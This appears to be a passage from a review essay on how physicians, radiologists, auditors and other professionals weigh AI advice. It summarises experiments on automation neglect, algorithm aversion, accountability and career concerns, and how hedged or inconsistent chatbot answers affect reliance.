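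The difference extended to treatment decisions. Among physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics, 40 percent changed their minds after a negative dipstick, and the share was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result (based on 210 decisions). Across all cases with a negative result, physicians prescribed antibiotics 31 percent more often with the AI than with the dipstick, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). After positive results, prescribing did not differ measurably between the groups.

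### Was the discount a mistake?

A belief that the dipstick was better than its stated figures does not explain why physicians trusted it more than the AI. Before the experiment, they estimated its sensitivity at 76 percent and its specificity at 50 percent on average, slightly worse than the figures they then received. Even physicians who had underestimated both figures revised their judgments less in response to the AI than to the dipstick.

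It is harder to rule out that the physicians doubted the AI's stated accuracy. They responded more strongly when it was higher, so they did pay attention to it. But a doctor with years of experience using dipsticks has some basis for believing a figure about their accuracy, while nobody had used this AI tool because it was hypothetical. Giving somewhat less weight to an unproven product seems reasonable.

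The AI also used diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which the physicians had just read in the case description. A physician who allowed for that overlap would revise their estimate slightly less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. Neither consideration justifies treating positive and negative results as equally informative, so the finding that physicians did so is stronger evidence of an error than the 41 percent figure is.

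The cases in the Danish study were written vignettes, with no patient to examine and no consequences for a wrong decision. The doctors were also new to the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 percent by the second year. The Danish figure may therefore overstate how much doctors discount a tool they have used for years. But the falling rejection rate, like any agreement rate, does not show that the radiologists got better at judging the tool.

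### Counting the dipstick twice

In three more cases, Huang and colleagues showed every physician an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed with each other. They told one group that the AI had already used the dipstick result in its prediction, and the other group that it had not.

Whether the AI has already used the dipstick result should affect how much weight a physician gives that result. Suppose the AI is as accurate as before, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for a positive result, and the dipstick is slightly worse, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 50 percent. A positive dipstick then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the two sources are independent, two positive results have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.8, which should raise the physician's estimate from 50 to 74 percent. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick, seeing the result adds no information,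 and her estimate should stay at 67 percent.

Both groups moved by about 21 points on average, with a difference of only 0.2 points between them. The extra dipstick result also affected prescribing. Physicians who had earlier seen only a positive AI result prescribed antibiotics in 8.5 percent of comparable cases. When they saw the same AI result alongside the dipstick result it already included, they prescribed about twice as often. That estimate comes from 130 decisions about low-risk patients, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

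More than three-quarters of the physicians said they wanted to see the dipstick result separately, though fewer than 30 percent thought they could interpret it better than the tool. This is a problem for efforts to make AI checkable by showing its inputs. Checking an output against other evidence, as the lung radiologists did, works only if the AI has not already used that evidence. The tool had already used the dipstick result, so that result cannot confirm the tool's output.

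### Recommendations without an accuracy figure

The Danish physicians had a sensitivity and a specificity, but many AI tools produce only a flag or a verdict, so the user can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to such recommendations. They showed 377 American adults photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers.

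Participants changed their estimates most when they were nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. The Grether model predicts roughly the opposite, because a person with strong evidence of her own should need strong opposing evidence to change her mind. If she gives the AI's output full weight, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 50 percent estimate by 17 points but a 5 percent estimate by less than 5. When the AI agreed with participants who were already confident, they hardly changed their estimates.

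One alternative model fits this behavior better. In this model, a person moves part of the way from her own belief to the closest belief compatible with the verdict. Someone at 5 percent who sees "More likely Over 21" is 45 points away from 50 percent, so even a partial move is large. Someone at 80 percent already agrees with the verdict and does not move. This model and a similar one predicted new answers more accurately than the Grether model did, whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was.

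Kovach and colleagues studied members of the public judging ages, so professionals may behave differently. But the results are a reason to treat b as a summary of behavior in one experiment rather than a fixed trait. The same person might appear to neglect an AI when unsure and overreact to it when confident.

### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford's hospital from chest X-rays. The AI in the study was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding, but no reasons. Before starting, the radiologists saw its accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output.

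The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI could use.

Most of the radiologists (159) never saw the same patient twice. Estimating b and d requires the same radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI, so the researchers also used two other designs. In one, 33 radiologists read each case under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the other, 35 radiologists read each case first without the AI and then with it.

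Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. On the two main categories of finding, the AI agreed with this panel more closely than 78 percent of the participants did. That ranking depends heavily on the panel. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, the AI outperformed only 43 to 48 percent of them.

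Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the gap between radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 percent, but on average it brought their estimates no closer to the panel's verdict. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4 percent.

The average effect of zero combines gains and losses. When the AI gave a low probability that a finding was present, below 20 percent, seeing its output made the radiologists more accurate. When the probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it made them less accurate. Too few cases had a probability above 80 percent to say much about them. The AI also improved accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was there.

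The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own information, which is strong automation neglect. If an AI output should raise a radiologist's probability estimate from 50 to 91 percent, a weight of 0.26 raises it to only about 65 percent. Low trust alone doesn't explain this, since only 16 percent of participants said in a survey afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

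The size of the neglect is less certain than the small standard errors suggest, because it depends on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities literally. A radiologist may write "30 percent" for a kind of case in which the panel finds the condition only 10 percent of the time. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own estimates for such miscalibration, the weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on their own information. The AI still received less than full weight, but there was hardly any automation neglect in the sense of radiologists giving the AI less weight than their own information. With or without this correction, the best-fitting version of the model was the one in which radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

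### Why underweighting alone does no harm

If the radiologists' only mistake had been to give good advice too little weight, the AI should have helped them a little and could not have made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a person who gives her own information full weight (d = 1), gives the AI less than full weight, and correctly accounts for any overlap between the two.

This is because someone who underweights evidence moves in the right direction but stops too early, so whenever her partial move crosses a decision threshold, the full move would have crossed it too. For example, the doctor who starts at 50 percent goes to 59 after a positive result instead of 67. If she treats patients above 55 percent, she treats this one, as would a doctor who followed Bayes' rule. If she treats only above 65 percent, she fails to act on a result that should have changed her decision,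 but she does what she would have done without the test.

Overweighting offers no such protection. With a b of 2, the same doctor would raise her estimate to 80 percent. If her threshold for treatment were 75 percent, she would treat a patient whom the evidence did not justify treating.

Signal dependence neglect can do harm even when the AI gets little weight, because it can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15 percent of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40 percent, while the AI's output is 30 percent. Taken by itself, 30 percent looks like evidence for the finding because it is twice the usual rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise the estimate to 62 percent at full weight, or to about 46 percent with a b of 0.26.

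But the AI's output is based on the same shadow. Suppose the AI usually gives about 50 percent for X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist. An output of 30 percent is then lower than expected, so she should have lowered her estimate below 40 percent instead of raising it above. Giving the AI little weight makes this error smaller, but her estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although a Bayesian would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what signal dependence neglect should do in each:

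- In 25 percent of cases, ignoring the overlap should still have moved the radiologist in the right direction and no further than was justified. Seeing the AI's output reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points.
- In 52 percent, the direction was right but the move could have been too large. The error grew by 3.2 points.
- In 23 percent, the radiologist should have moved in the wrong direction. The error grew by 4.2 points.

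Underweighting alone would have reduced the error in all of these groups. The mathematical result requires d to be exactly 1, but the main estimate is 0.88. People who discount their own evidence whenever an AI is present can also end up worse off, which may explain part of the harm.

### Differences among radiologists

Only 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI on the two main categories of finding. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 participants in the same experiment and found that years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

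Radiologists' skill did not predict how much they gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, and found no statistically significant relationship between the two. Measuring both on the same patients makes weaker radiologists appear to gain most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases without AI will probably do better on them next time, with or without help.

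Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the question using all 227 radiologists and added a measure of self-knowledge, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI. A plausible reason is that a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to rely on the AI. Once Martin accounted for self-knowledge, less accurate radiologists also gained more.

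However, the effects are small. A one-standard-deviation improvement in self-knowledge was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, and the association was not significant in the 140-person subsample or with some other measures of confidence. Martin's data also cannot show that training radiologists to judge themselves better would help them gain more from AI.

The size of the AI's errors mattered far more. Yu and colleagues measured error on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel's opinion, its help reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, it increased their error by almost 17 points.

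This is consistent with the low weight that radiologists gave the AI, because a small weight on an extreme output still has a large effect. If 4 percent of patients have a finding and the AI gives a probability of 90 percent, the likelihood ratio is more than 200. With a b of 0.26, that raises a radiologist's estimate from 10 percent to about 31 percent. A professional can therefore underweight an AI in general and still be misled when its output is both extreme and wrong.

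### Radiologist, AI or both?

Because AI help sometimes made radiologists worse, Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's predicted probability to calculate whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They priced a radiologist's reading at 10 dollars and tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can indicate pneumonia, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51 percent, mostly without seeing the AI's output. The AI alone did better than a radiologist with its help when it was confident, but radiologists did better without its help when it was uncertain.

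Radiologists who followed Bayes' rule would change the answer. Even at a cost of 10,000 dollars per missed diagnosis, the AI would decide 21 percent of cases alone, and in the rest a radiologist would use its output. The case for keeping them apart therefore rests on how these radiologists combined evidence, and it would weaken if training could correct their errors. (Hospitals can also separate the roles of AI and radiologist in other ways.)

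The calculation also depends on using the Mount Sinai panel as the standard. If an AI ranks below the average radiologist under another standard, the case for letting it decide alone is weaker. The calculation considers only one finding at a time, but a radiologist who still has to check the X-ray for a dozen other conditions saves little time when the AI handles one.

CheXpert is also seven years old. A more accurate model would probably make fewer of the uncertain predictions that did harm, but radiologists who still gave it too little weight would waste more good advice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to generative AI. A chatbot's written answer usually comes without a reliable probability, so a hospital would first need another way to tell which cases the AI should handle alone.

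## Why do professionals discount AI advice?

The Danish physicians gave an AI less weight than a dipstick with the same stated accuracy. Psychologists and economists have proposed several possible reasons for this, and the remedy depends on the reason. Better information about the tool might help a doctor who overreacts to a single error, but it will not help one who worries about looking incompetent.

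### Algorithms lose trust faster when they err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. In three of their five studies, participants used application data to predict how business students had ranked in their class. In the other two, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same data.

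Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts alongside the true answers, another saw a person's, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was a stranger.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of those who saw both the model's and the person's forecasts, 83 percent of whom had seen the model outperform the person. In all four studies, seeing the model's errors reduced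 participants' confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one.

Some of the confidence that participants lost in the model had been unwarranted. In the first study, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time. Participants who had seen only the model's results guessed 28 percent, which was closer to the rate of about 18 percent implied by the bonuses. They had learned that the task was hard for the model but did not conclude that it was hard for them too. They guessed 33 percent for themselves, when the true figure was about 14 percent.

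A sharp reaction to one error can also be reasonable if the tool is new. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be right 90 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time. An error is four times as probable from the worse model, so one error should raise her estimate of the chance that she has the worse one from 50 to 80 percent. The same error from a colleague she has worked with for ten years should barely change her opinion of that colleague. This argument does not apply to the participants who bet on a stranger, since they knew no more about the stranger than about the model.

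Expertise may make people react more strongly to how an AI performs. *Training and AI Aversion* compared people trained on a prediction task with a control group that had equivalent experience. The trained group was slightly more willing to use AI advice at first. But they discounted it more after a case in which the AI happened to do badly, and relied on it more after a case in which it beat them. Gao, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Expertise, Personal Experience and Algorithm Aversion*, registered what appears to be a follow-up, in which participants practiced predicting either exam scores from applications or celebrities' body mass index from photographs. These "experts" had only a short training session, so a radiologist with 20 years of experience may react differently.

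This explanation applies only when people see the AI's errors. It fits the breast radiologists at Urbanside, who had watched their tool mark harmless spots for years, but it fits the Danish physicians poorly because their AI was hypothetical and had no record. People usually don't see the errors in loan-loss estimates, and Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more willingly in such cases.

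The participants also thought people learned from mistakes better than the model did. Auditors seem to value this ability in software too. Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025) describes experiments in which experienced auditors and people with business degrees estimated or evaluated a patent's value. When the value was highly uncertain, they relied more on an algorithm that learned from new data than on one that did not. The experiments compared two algorithms, so they do not show whether auditors would trust a learning algorithm as much as a person.

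### The appeal of a near-perfect forecast

People may also prefer human judgment because it is less consistent. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people will therefore accept a higher chance of a very bad forecast in exchange for a higher chance of a very good one.

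This can favor the less accurate source. Suppose an auditor's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size in millions of euros. Her firm's model always misses by 9 million, so her displeasure is 3. A human specialist is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 million the other half. His average error is 12.5 million, 39 percent larger than the model's, but her average displeasure is only 2.5, so she prefers him. If loan losses were so predictable that the model missed by only 1 million, her displeasure would fall to 1 and she would prefer the model. According to the theory, then, resistance should be greatest where outcomes are hardest to predict.

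Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. It makes sense in a contest that only the closest guess can win. But in an audit, a small error may not matter to anyone who reads the accounts, while a large one can mislead investors, so auditors should be especially wary of large errors.

People may also judge an algorithm by the wrong standard. In another study by Dietvorst, which Chicago Booth describes, participants who were told that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. It would have been more sensible to choose the method that came closer to the goal.

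Neither idea explains the Danish result, because the dipstick was no more likely than the AI to give a near-perfect answer and came no closer to any goal.

### Confidence in one's own expertise

Professionals might discount an AI simply because they discount everyone. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested this with a measure that is common in research on advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

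If the auditor estimates 30 million euros and revises this to 33 million after seeing the model's figure of 42 million, she has given the advice a weight of 25 percent. People typically give another person's advice a weight of 30 to 35 percent. When the adviser is a randomly chosen peer, people would generally do better by averaging the two estimates, a weight of 50 percent.

In one experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the American government or its contractors. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three future events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw identical advice, labeled as coming from either people or an algorithm, and could revise their answers.

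The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to either source. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but with algorithmic advice the professionals did worse than the online workers.

The accuracy result rests on three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12 percent chance of new sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the professionals were on average seven years older than the online workers. Still, the professionals did not forecast better than the online workers, which makes their confidence harder to defend.

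These professionals showed automation neglect without algorithm aversion. Many studies cannot separate the two because their participants choose only between an algorithm and themselves. Logg and colleagues had some participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and a stranger's, and others between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The first group chose the algorithm 88 percent of the time, and the second 66 percent. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, so the difference came from what participants thought of themselves.

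The Danish physicians did not discount the dipstick reading, so general stubbornness does not explain why they discounted the AI's prediction. However, an AI's predicted diagnosis might feel like a rival opinion in a way that a dipstick reading may not.

### Answering for the decision

Professionals have to justify their decisions to managers, clients, inspectors and sometimes courts. Auditors are a useful test case because they often weigh a client's estimate against contrary evidence from their own firm. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's figures when the contrary evidence came from an AI system rather than a human specialist.

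In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the research, 170 senior associates at the four largest accounting firms read about a bank whose allowance for loan losses looked too low, which would overstate its earnings by 28 million dollars. The associates had about four years of experience on average. The evidence for this misstatement came from either the audit firm's human specialists or its AI system, in otherwise identical reports. The bank's managers preferred to make no correction.

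The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans. In one version, its staff used their judgment and a variety of methods. In the other, they applied market price data in a uniform way. The auditors proposed these average corrections, in millions of dollars:

| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank relied on staff judgment | Bank relied on market data |
|---|---|---|
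| Human specialists | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| AI system | 19.9 | 11.2 |

When the bank had relied on judgment, it made no measurable difference whether the auditors' evidence came from AI or from specialists. When the bank had used market data, auditors with AI evidence proposed a correction 43 percent smaller than auditors with specialist evidence did. The data made the bank's figure seem objective, but its managers had used only the two most favorable of three price indices, so the auditors who discounted the AI were probably making a mistake.

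The auditors rated the quality of the bank's evidence higher when it used market data, whichever source contradicted it. But that rating affected their proposed corrections much more when the contradiction came from the AI. The difference was in how they used the evidence, so it would be easy to miss in a survey of their opinions. The result is somewhat fragile because it depends on excluding 29 participants who misremembered key details of the case. When the researchers included them, the combined effect of source and method was no longer significant (p = 0.16).

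The researchers attribute the pattern to algorithm aversion, but accountability might also explain it. An auditor who proposes a correction has to defend it to managers who do not want it, and she may find it hard to cite an AI system against a table of market prices. The experiment varied only the source of the evidence and the bank's method, so it cannot show whether the auditors anticipated such an argument.

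Other experiments suggest that professionals have reason to worry about how others will judge their use of AI. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* reports that jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when AI performed audit work. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals can be equally critical. PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* describes four studies in which advisers rated clients who had also consulted an AI as less competent and less warm. The advisers also became less willing to work with these clients, and the drop was larger than for clients who had consulted a second human adviser. These clients had consulted the AI behind the advisers' backs,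 so advisers might be kinder to a colleague who uses the firm's own tool.

Fear of blame can also push professionals toward the AI. If the auditor rejects the 42 million and the bank later collapses, the file will show that she had a warning from her firm's own model. Some Allegheny workers, under pressure not to override, followed scores they disagreed with. Accountability therefore explains why professionals discount AI advice only in cases where following it is harder to defend than ignoring it.

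### Following the AI as a sign of weakness

A doctor may worry that changing her diagnosis after seeing an AI's will reveal that its judgment is better than hers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this worry in *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors*. The model, which is purely theoretical, predicts that doctors may follow an AI more when they can't see its reasons.

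In the model, a patient takes two tests, L and R. One is critical, meaning it is abnormal if and only if the patient has the disease. The other is sometimes abnormal for unrelated reasons. The doctor and the AI both need two skills. Attention is the probability of noticing an abnormality that is there. Comprehension is the probability of correctly judging which test is critical. Each diagnoses the disease when they notice an abnormality on the test they consider critical.

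Suppose the doctor considers L critical, sees nothing wrong on it and concludes that the patient is healthy, but the AI diagnoses the disease. The AI may have found an abnormality on L that she overlooked, which Li and colleagues call an attention difference. She should then change her diagnosis however skilled she is. Or the AI may have found nothing on L and based its diagnosis on R, which is a comprehension difference. She should then change her diagnosis only if her own comprehension is poor enough.

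If the AI shows its findings, the doctor knows which kind of disagreement she faces. If it gives only a verdict, she has to average over both:

P(disease) = P(attention difference) × P(disease, given an attention difference) + P(comprehension difference) × P(disease, given a comprehension difference)

She changes her diagnosis if the result is at least 50 percent. The chance that she overlooked something can be enough to persuade her, even though she would have rejected the AI's judgment about the tests.

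In a hypothetical example, a strong doctor, who always knows which test is critical, has 1,000 patients with a visible but irrelevant abnormality on test R. Of these, 300 have the disease, so their L test is abnormal too. She misses half of the abnormalities on L, so she considers 850 patients healthy, including 150 who are ill. The AI notices every abnormality but misidentifies the critical test 10 percent of the time. Among those 850 patients, it flags all 150 who are ill, because both of their tests are abnormal, and 70 of the 700 who are healthy, because it mistakes R for the critical test.

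Of the AI's 220 flags, 150 (68 percent) are correct, so she should follow every flag if she sees only the verdicts. If she also sees the findings, she can do better by accepting the 150 flags where the AI found something on L and rejecting the other 70.

Now take a weaker doctor, who identifies the critical test only 70 percent of the time. She and the AI both see an abnormality on R alone. She thinks L is critical, while the AI, which is right about this 90 percent of the time, thinks it is R. If the disease and unrelated abnormalities are equally common, the probability that the patient is ill is

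(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79 percent

She should follow the AI. But Li and colleagues assume that she cares only about convincing an evaluator, such as her manager, that she is a strong doctor. The evaluator sees her findings, both of her diagnoses, and whatever the AI reveals. A strong doctor would never defer to the AI on which test is critical, so deferring would show that she is the weaker doctor. She therefore keeps her diagnosis, and a patient who is probably ill goes untreated.

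If doctors see the AI's verdict but not its findings, strong doctors follow the verdict too, because they might have overlooked something. Changing a diagnosis then no longer reveals weakness, so weaker doctors are freer to follow the AI. However, strong doctors now also accept the AI's 70 false alarms. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the doctors' skills, hiding the findings improves overall accuracy if strong doctors are rare enough.

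The model makes the extreme assumption that doctors care only about reputation, though Li and colleagues say the result holds if doctors also care about accuracy, as long as they care enough about reputation. The model also assumes that the evaluator never learns whether the patient was ill. If managers could check outcomes, wrongly rejecting advice would also damage a doctor's reputation, so worry about reputation should influence doctors most where decisions are hard to verify.

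Li and colleagues use the model to explain why Urbanside's lung radiologists followed their tool more than its breast radiologists followed theirs. In the model's terms, disagreements about lung nodules were mostly attention differences, while those about breast abnormalities were more often comprehension differences. The bone-age tool is harder to explain, because it gave only a figure, yet the radiologists rarely followed it. This fits the model if a hand x-ray contains little that a specialist would overlook, because the radiologist would then attribute any disagreement to interpretation. The fieldwork at Urbanside also suggests simpler reasons, such as a lack of time or of further evidence to consult.

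### Evidence that people do not discount AI

Many experiments find no discount, or the reverse. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed how much a person weighed from a photograph and then saw the same advice under different labels. They gave the advice a weight of 45 percent if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. Dietvorst and colleagues' results are compatible with this because, as Logg and colleagues point out, the control groups in those studies, who had seen no errors, either preferred the model or were indifferent.

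Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separated two possible sources of a discount. People may believe that AI is less able, or they may dislike relying on it whatever its ability. In simplified form:

Discount = w × (believed ability of people − believed ability of AI) + extra dislike of using AI

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and falls as a person learns more about the quality of the particular answer. If someone can check the answer perfectly, w is 0 and dislike is the only remaining reason to discount it. Beliefs about AI in general should therefore matter most when an output is hard to verify.

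Antoniou asked 349 people in Britain to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and paid them for each correct judgment. All participants saw the same answers, but one group was told they came from economists, another that they came from chatbots, and a third was told nothing about the source. Participants did not favor the economists, even on questions that required more judgment.

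Each comparison involved fewer than 140 people, so the experiment could have missed a small discount. It also left out most of the pressures that professionals face. Participants had not recorded an opinion before the AI contradicted it, and nobody would judge their competence by whether they agreed with the AI. The result is therefore evidence against a general dislike of AI, but it provides little evidence about the effects of professional pride or accountability.

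Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, both found that the answer depends on the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favorable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

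According to MIT Sloan, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) reviewed more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not need personalization. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions. Professionals may think their work meets neither, because they treat each patient or client as a special case. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* found that investment experts trusted AI to use explicit knowledge but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words.

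Doubts about the AI's capability may also explain the Danish result better than accountability or career concerns do, since the physicians were responding to a written case that carried no risk of a lawsuit and no chance of promotion.

### Mistakes and incentives

Whether discounting AI advice is a mistake depends partly on whose interests count. If a doctor would be ashamed to follow the AI, or an auditor would struggle to defend its figure to a client, ignoring it may be the sensible choice for them, even though it leaves the patient or the investor worse off. Accuracy figures and statistical training will not change this behavior, because the professional may already know that the AI is probably right. An employer would have to change how it treats professionals who follow the AI, for example by judging their decisions on the evidence available at the time, whether or not they changed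 their minds.

Reacting more harshly to an algorithm's errors than to a person's is a mistake by any standard when the person errs more, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost money by doing so. Gambling on a near-perfect forecast is a mistake in any job where large errors do disproportionate harm. Better information could help with both. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, examines letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts.

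Confidence in one's own expertise is harder to classify. It is justified when a professional knows something relevant that the AI does not, such as what a patient said in the consulting room, but not when she is more certain than her record warrants. The national security professionals appear to have been overconfident, but a professional who rarely learns how her decisions turned out has little chance to find out whether she is too.

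## How do ambiguous and inconsistent answers affect reliance?

Pride, incentives and beliefs about AI can all lead professionals to discount its advice. Sometimes the advice itself also gives them a reason for doubt. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI whether a court would enforce a clause in a client's contract. The result could leave her uncertain in four ways:

- The AI gives a middling probability, such as a 55 percent chance of enforcement.
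- It uses hedged wording, such as "I'm not certain, but the clause is probably enforceable."
- It answers yes in the morning, and no when she repeats the question in the afternoon.
- It answers yes, but a second AI answers no.

A middling probability can be a good answer. If courts enforce about 55 percent of such clauses, 55 percent may be the best estimate anyone could give. A middling probability can also be more informative than it looks. If 3 percent of a bank's borrowers usually default and a model gives one of them a 50 percent chance, that borrower's estimated odds of default are about 32 times the usual odds. An auditor who dismisses this estimate as uninformative will miss a strong warning. People can also read too much into these numbers, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment appear to have done.

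Hedged wording and conflicting answers are different, because they may be signs that the AI is unreliable on this particular question.

### Why answers vary and wording misleads

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60 percent and "no" has 40 percent, a lawyer who asks the same question repeatedly will get "no" about four times in ten. Rephrasing the question changes the probabilities, and an objection from the user can too.

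Researchers can use these probabilities to measure a model's internal confidence, but the lawyer sees only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, offer two conjectures about why the text may sound more certain than the probabilities justify. The first is that once an answer begins with "yes", the most probable continuation is an argument for "yes", even if "no" was nearly as likely. The second is that developers train models toward answers that people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed explanations.

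*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that a model's wording should match its internal confidence. "I'm confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I'm not sure" would mean that it might give a conflicting one. The lawyer could tell from a single answer whether the model was likely to contradict itself, which she can now learn only by repeating her question. Yona and colleagues think current models do this poorly, though they cite promising results from special prompts and further training. Hedging every answer would not help, because the lawyer could not tell which hedges were warranted.

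### How readers respond to hedged wording

Small changes in an answer's wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task for *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants chose between relying on an answer and looking it up. Only 4 percent relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92 percent for "I'm completely sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 responses, so small differences between phrases mean little.

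Whether an AI expresses doubt in the first person may also affect reliance. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, people looked up medical information with an AI search engine. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such research, the experiment paired wrong answers with doubts in either the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but..."). In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) write that this and similar experiments show that some ways of expressing uncertainty improve reliance and others do not.

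Readers clearly notice hedges, but ordinary AI answers may contain few of them. Steyvers and colleagues compared the internal confidence of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) with people's confidence in the same answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions, and estimated the probability that a model's answer to each was right.

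The researchers used AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants' confidence after reading the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance (0.5). The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that did not reach the reader.

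In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. Participants were more confident when explanations sounded surer or were longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

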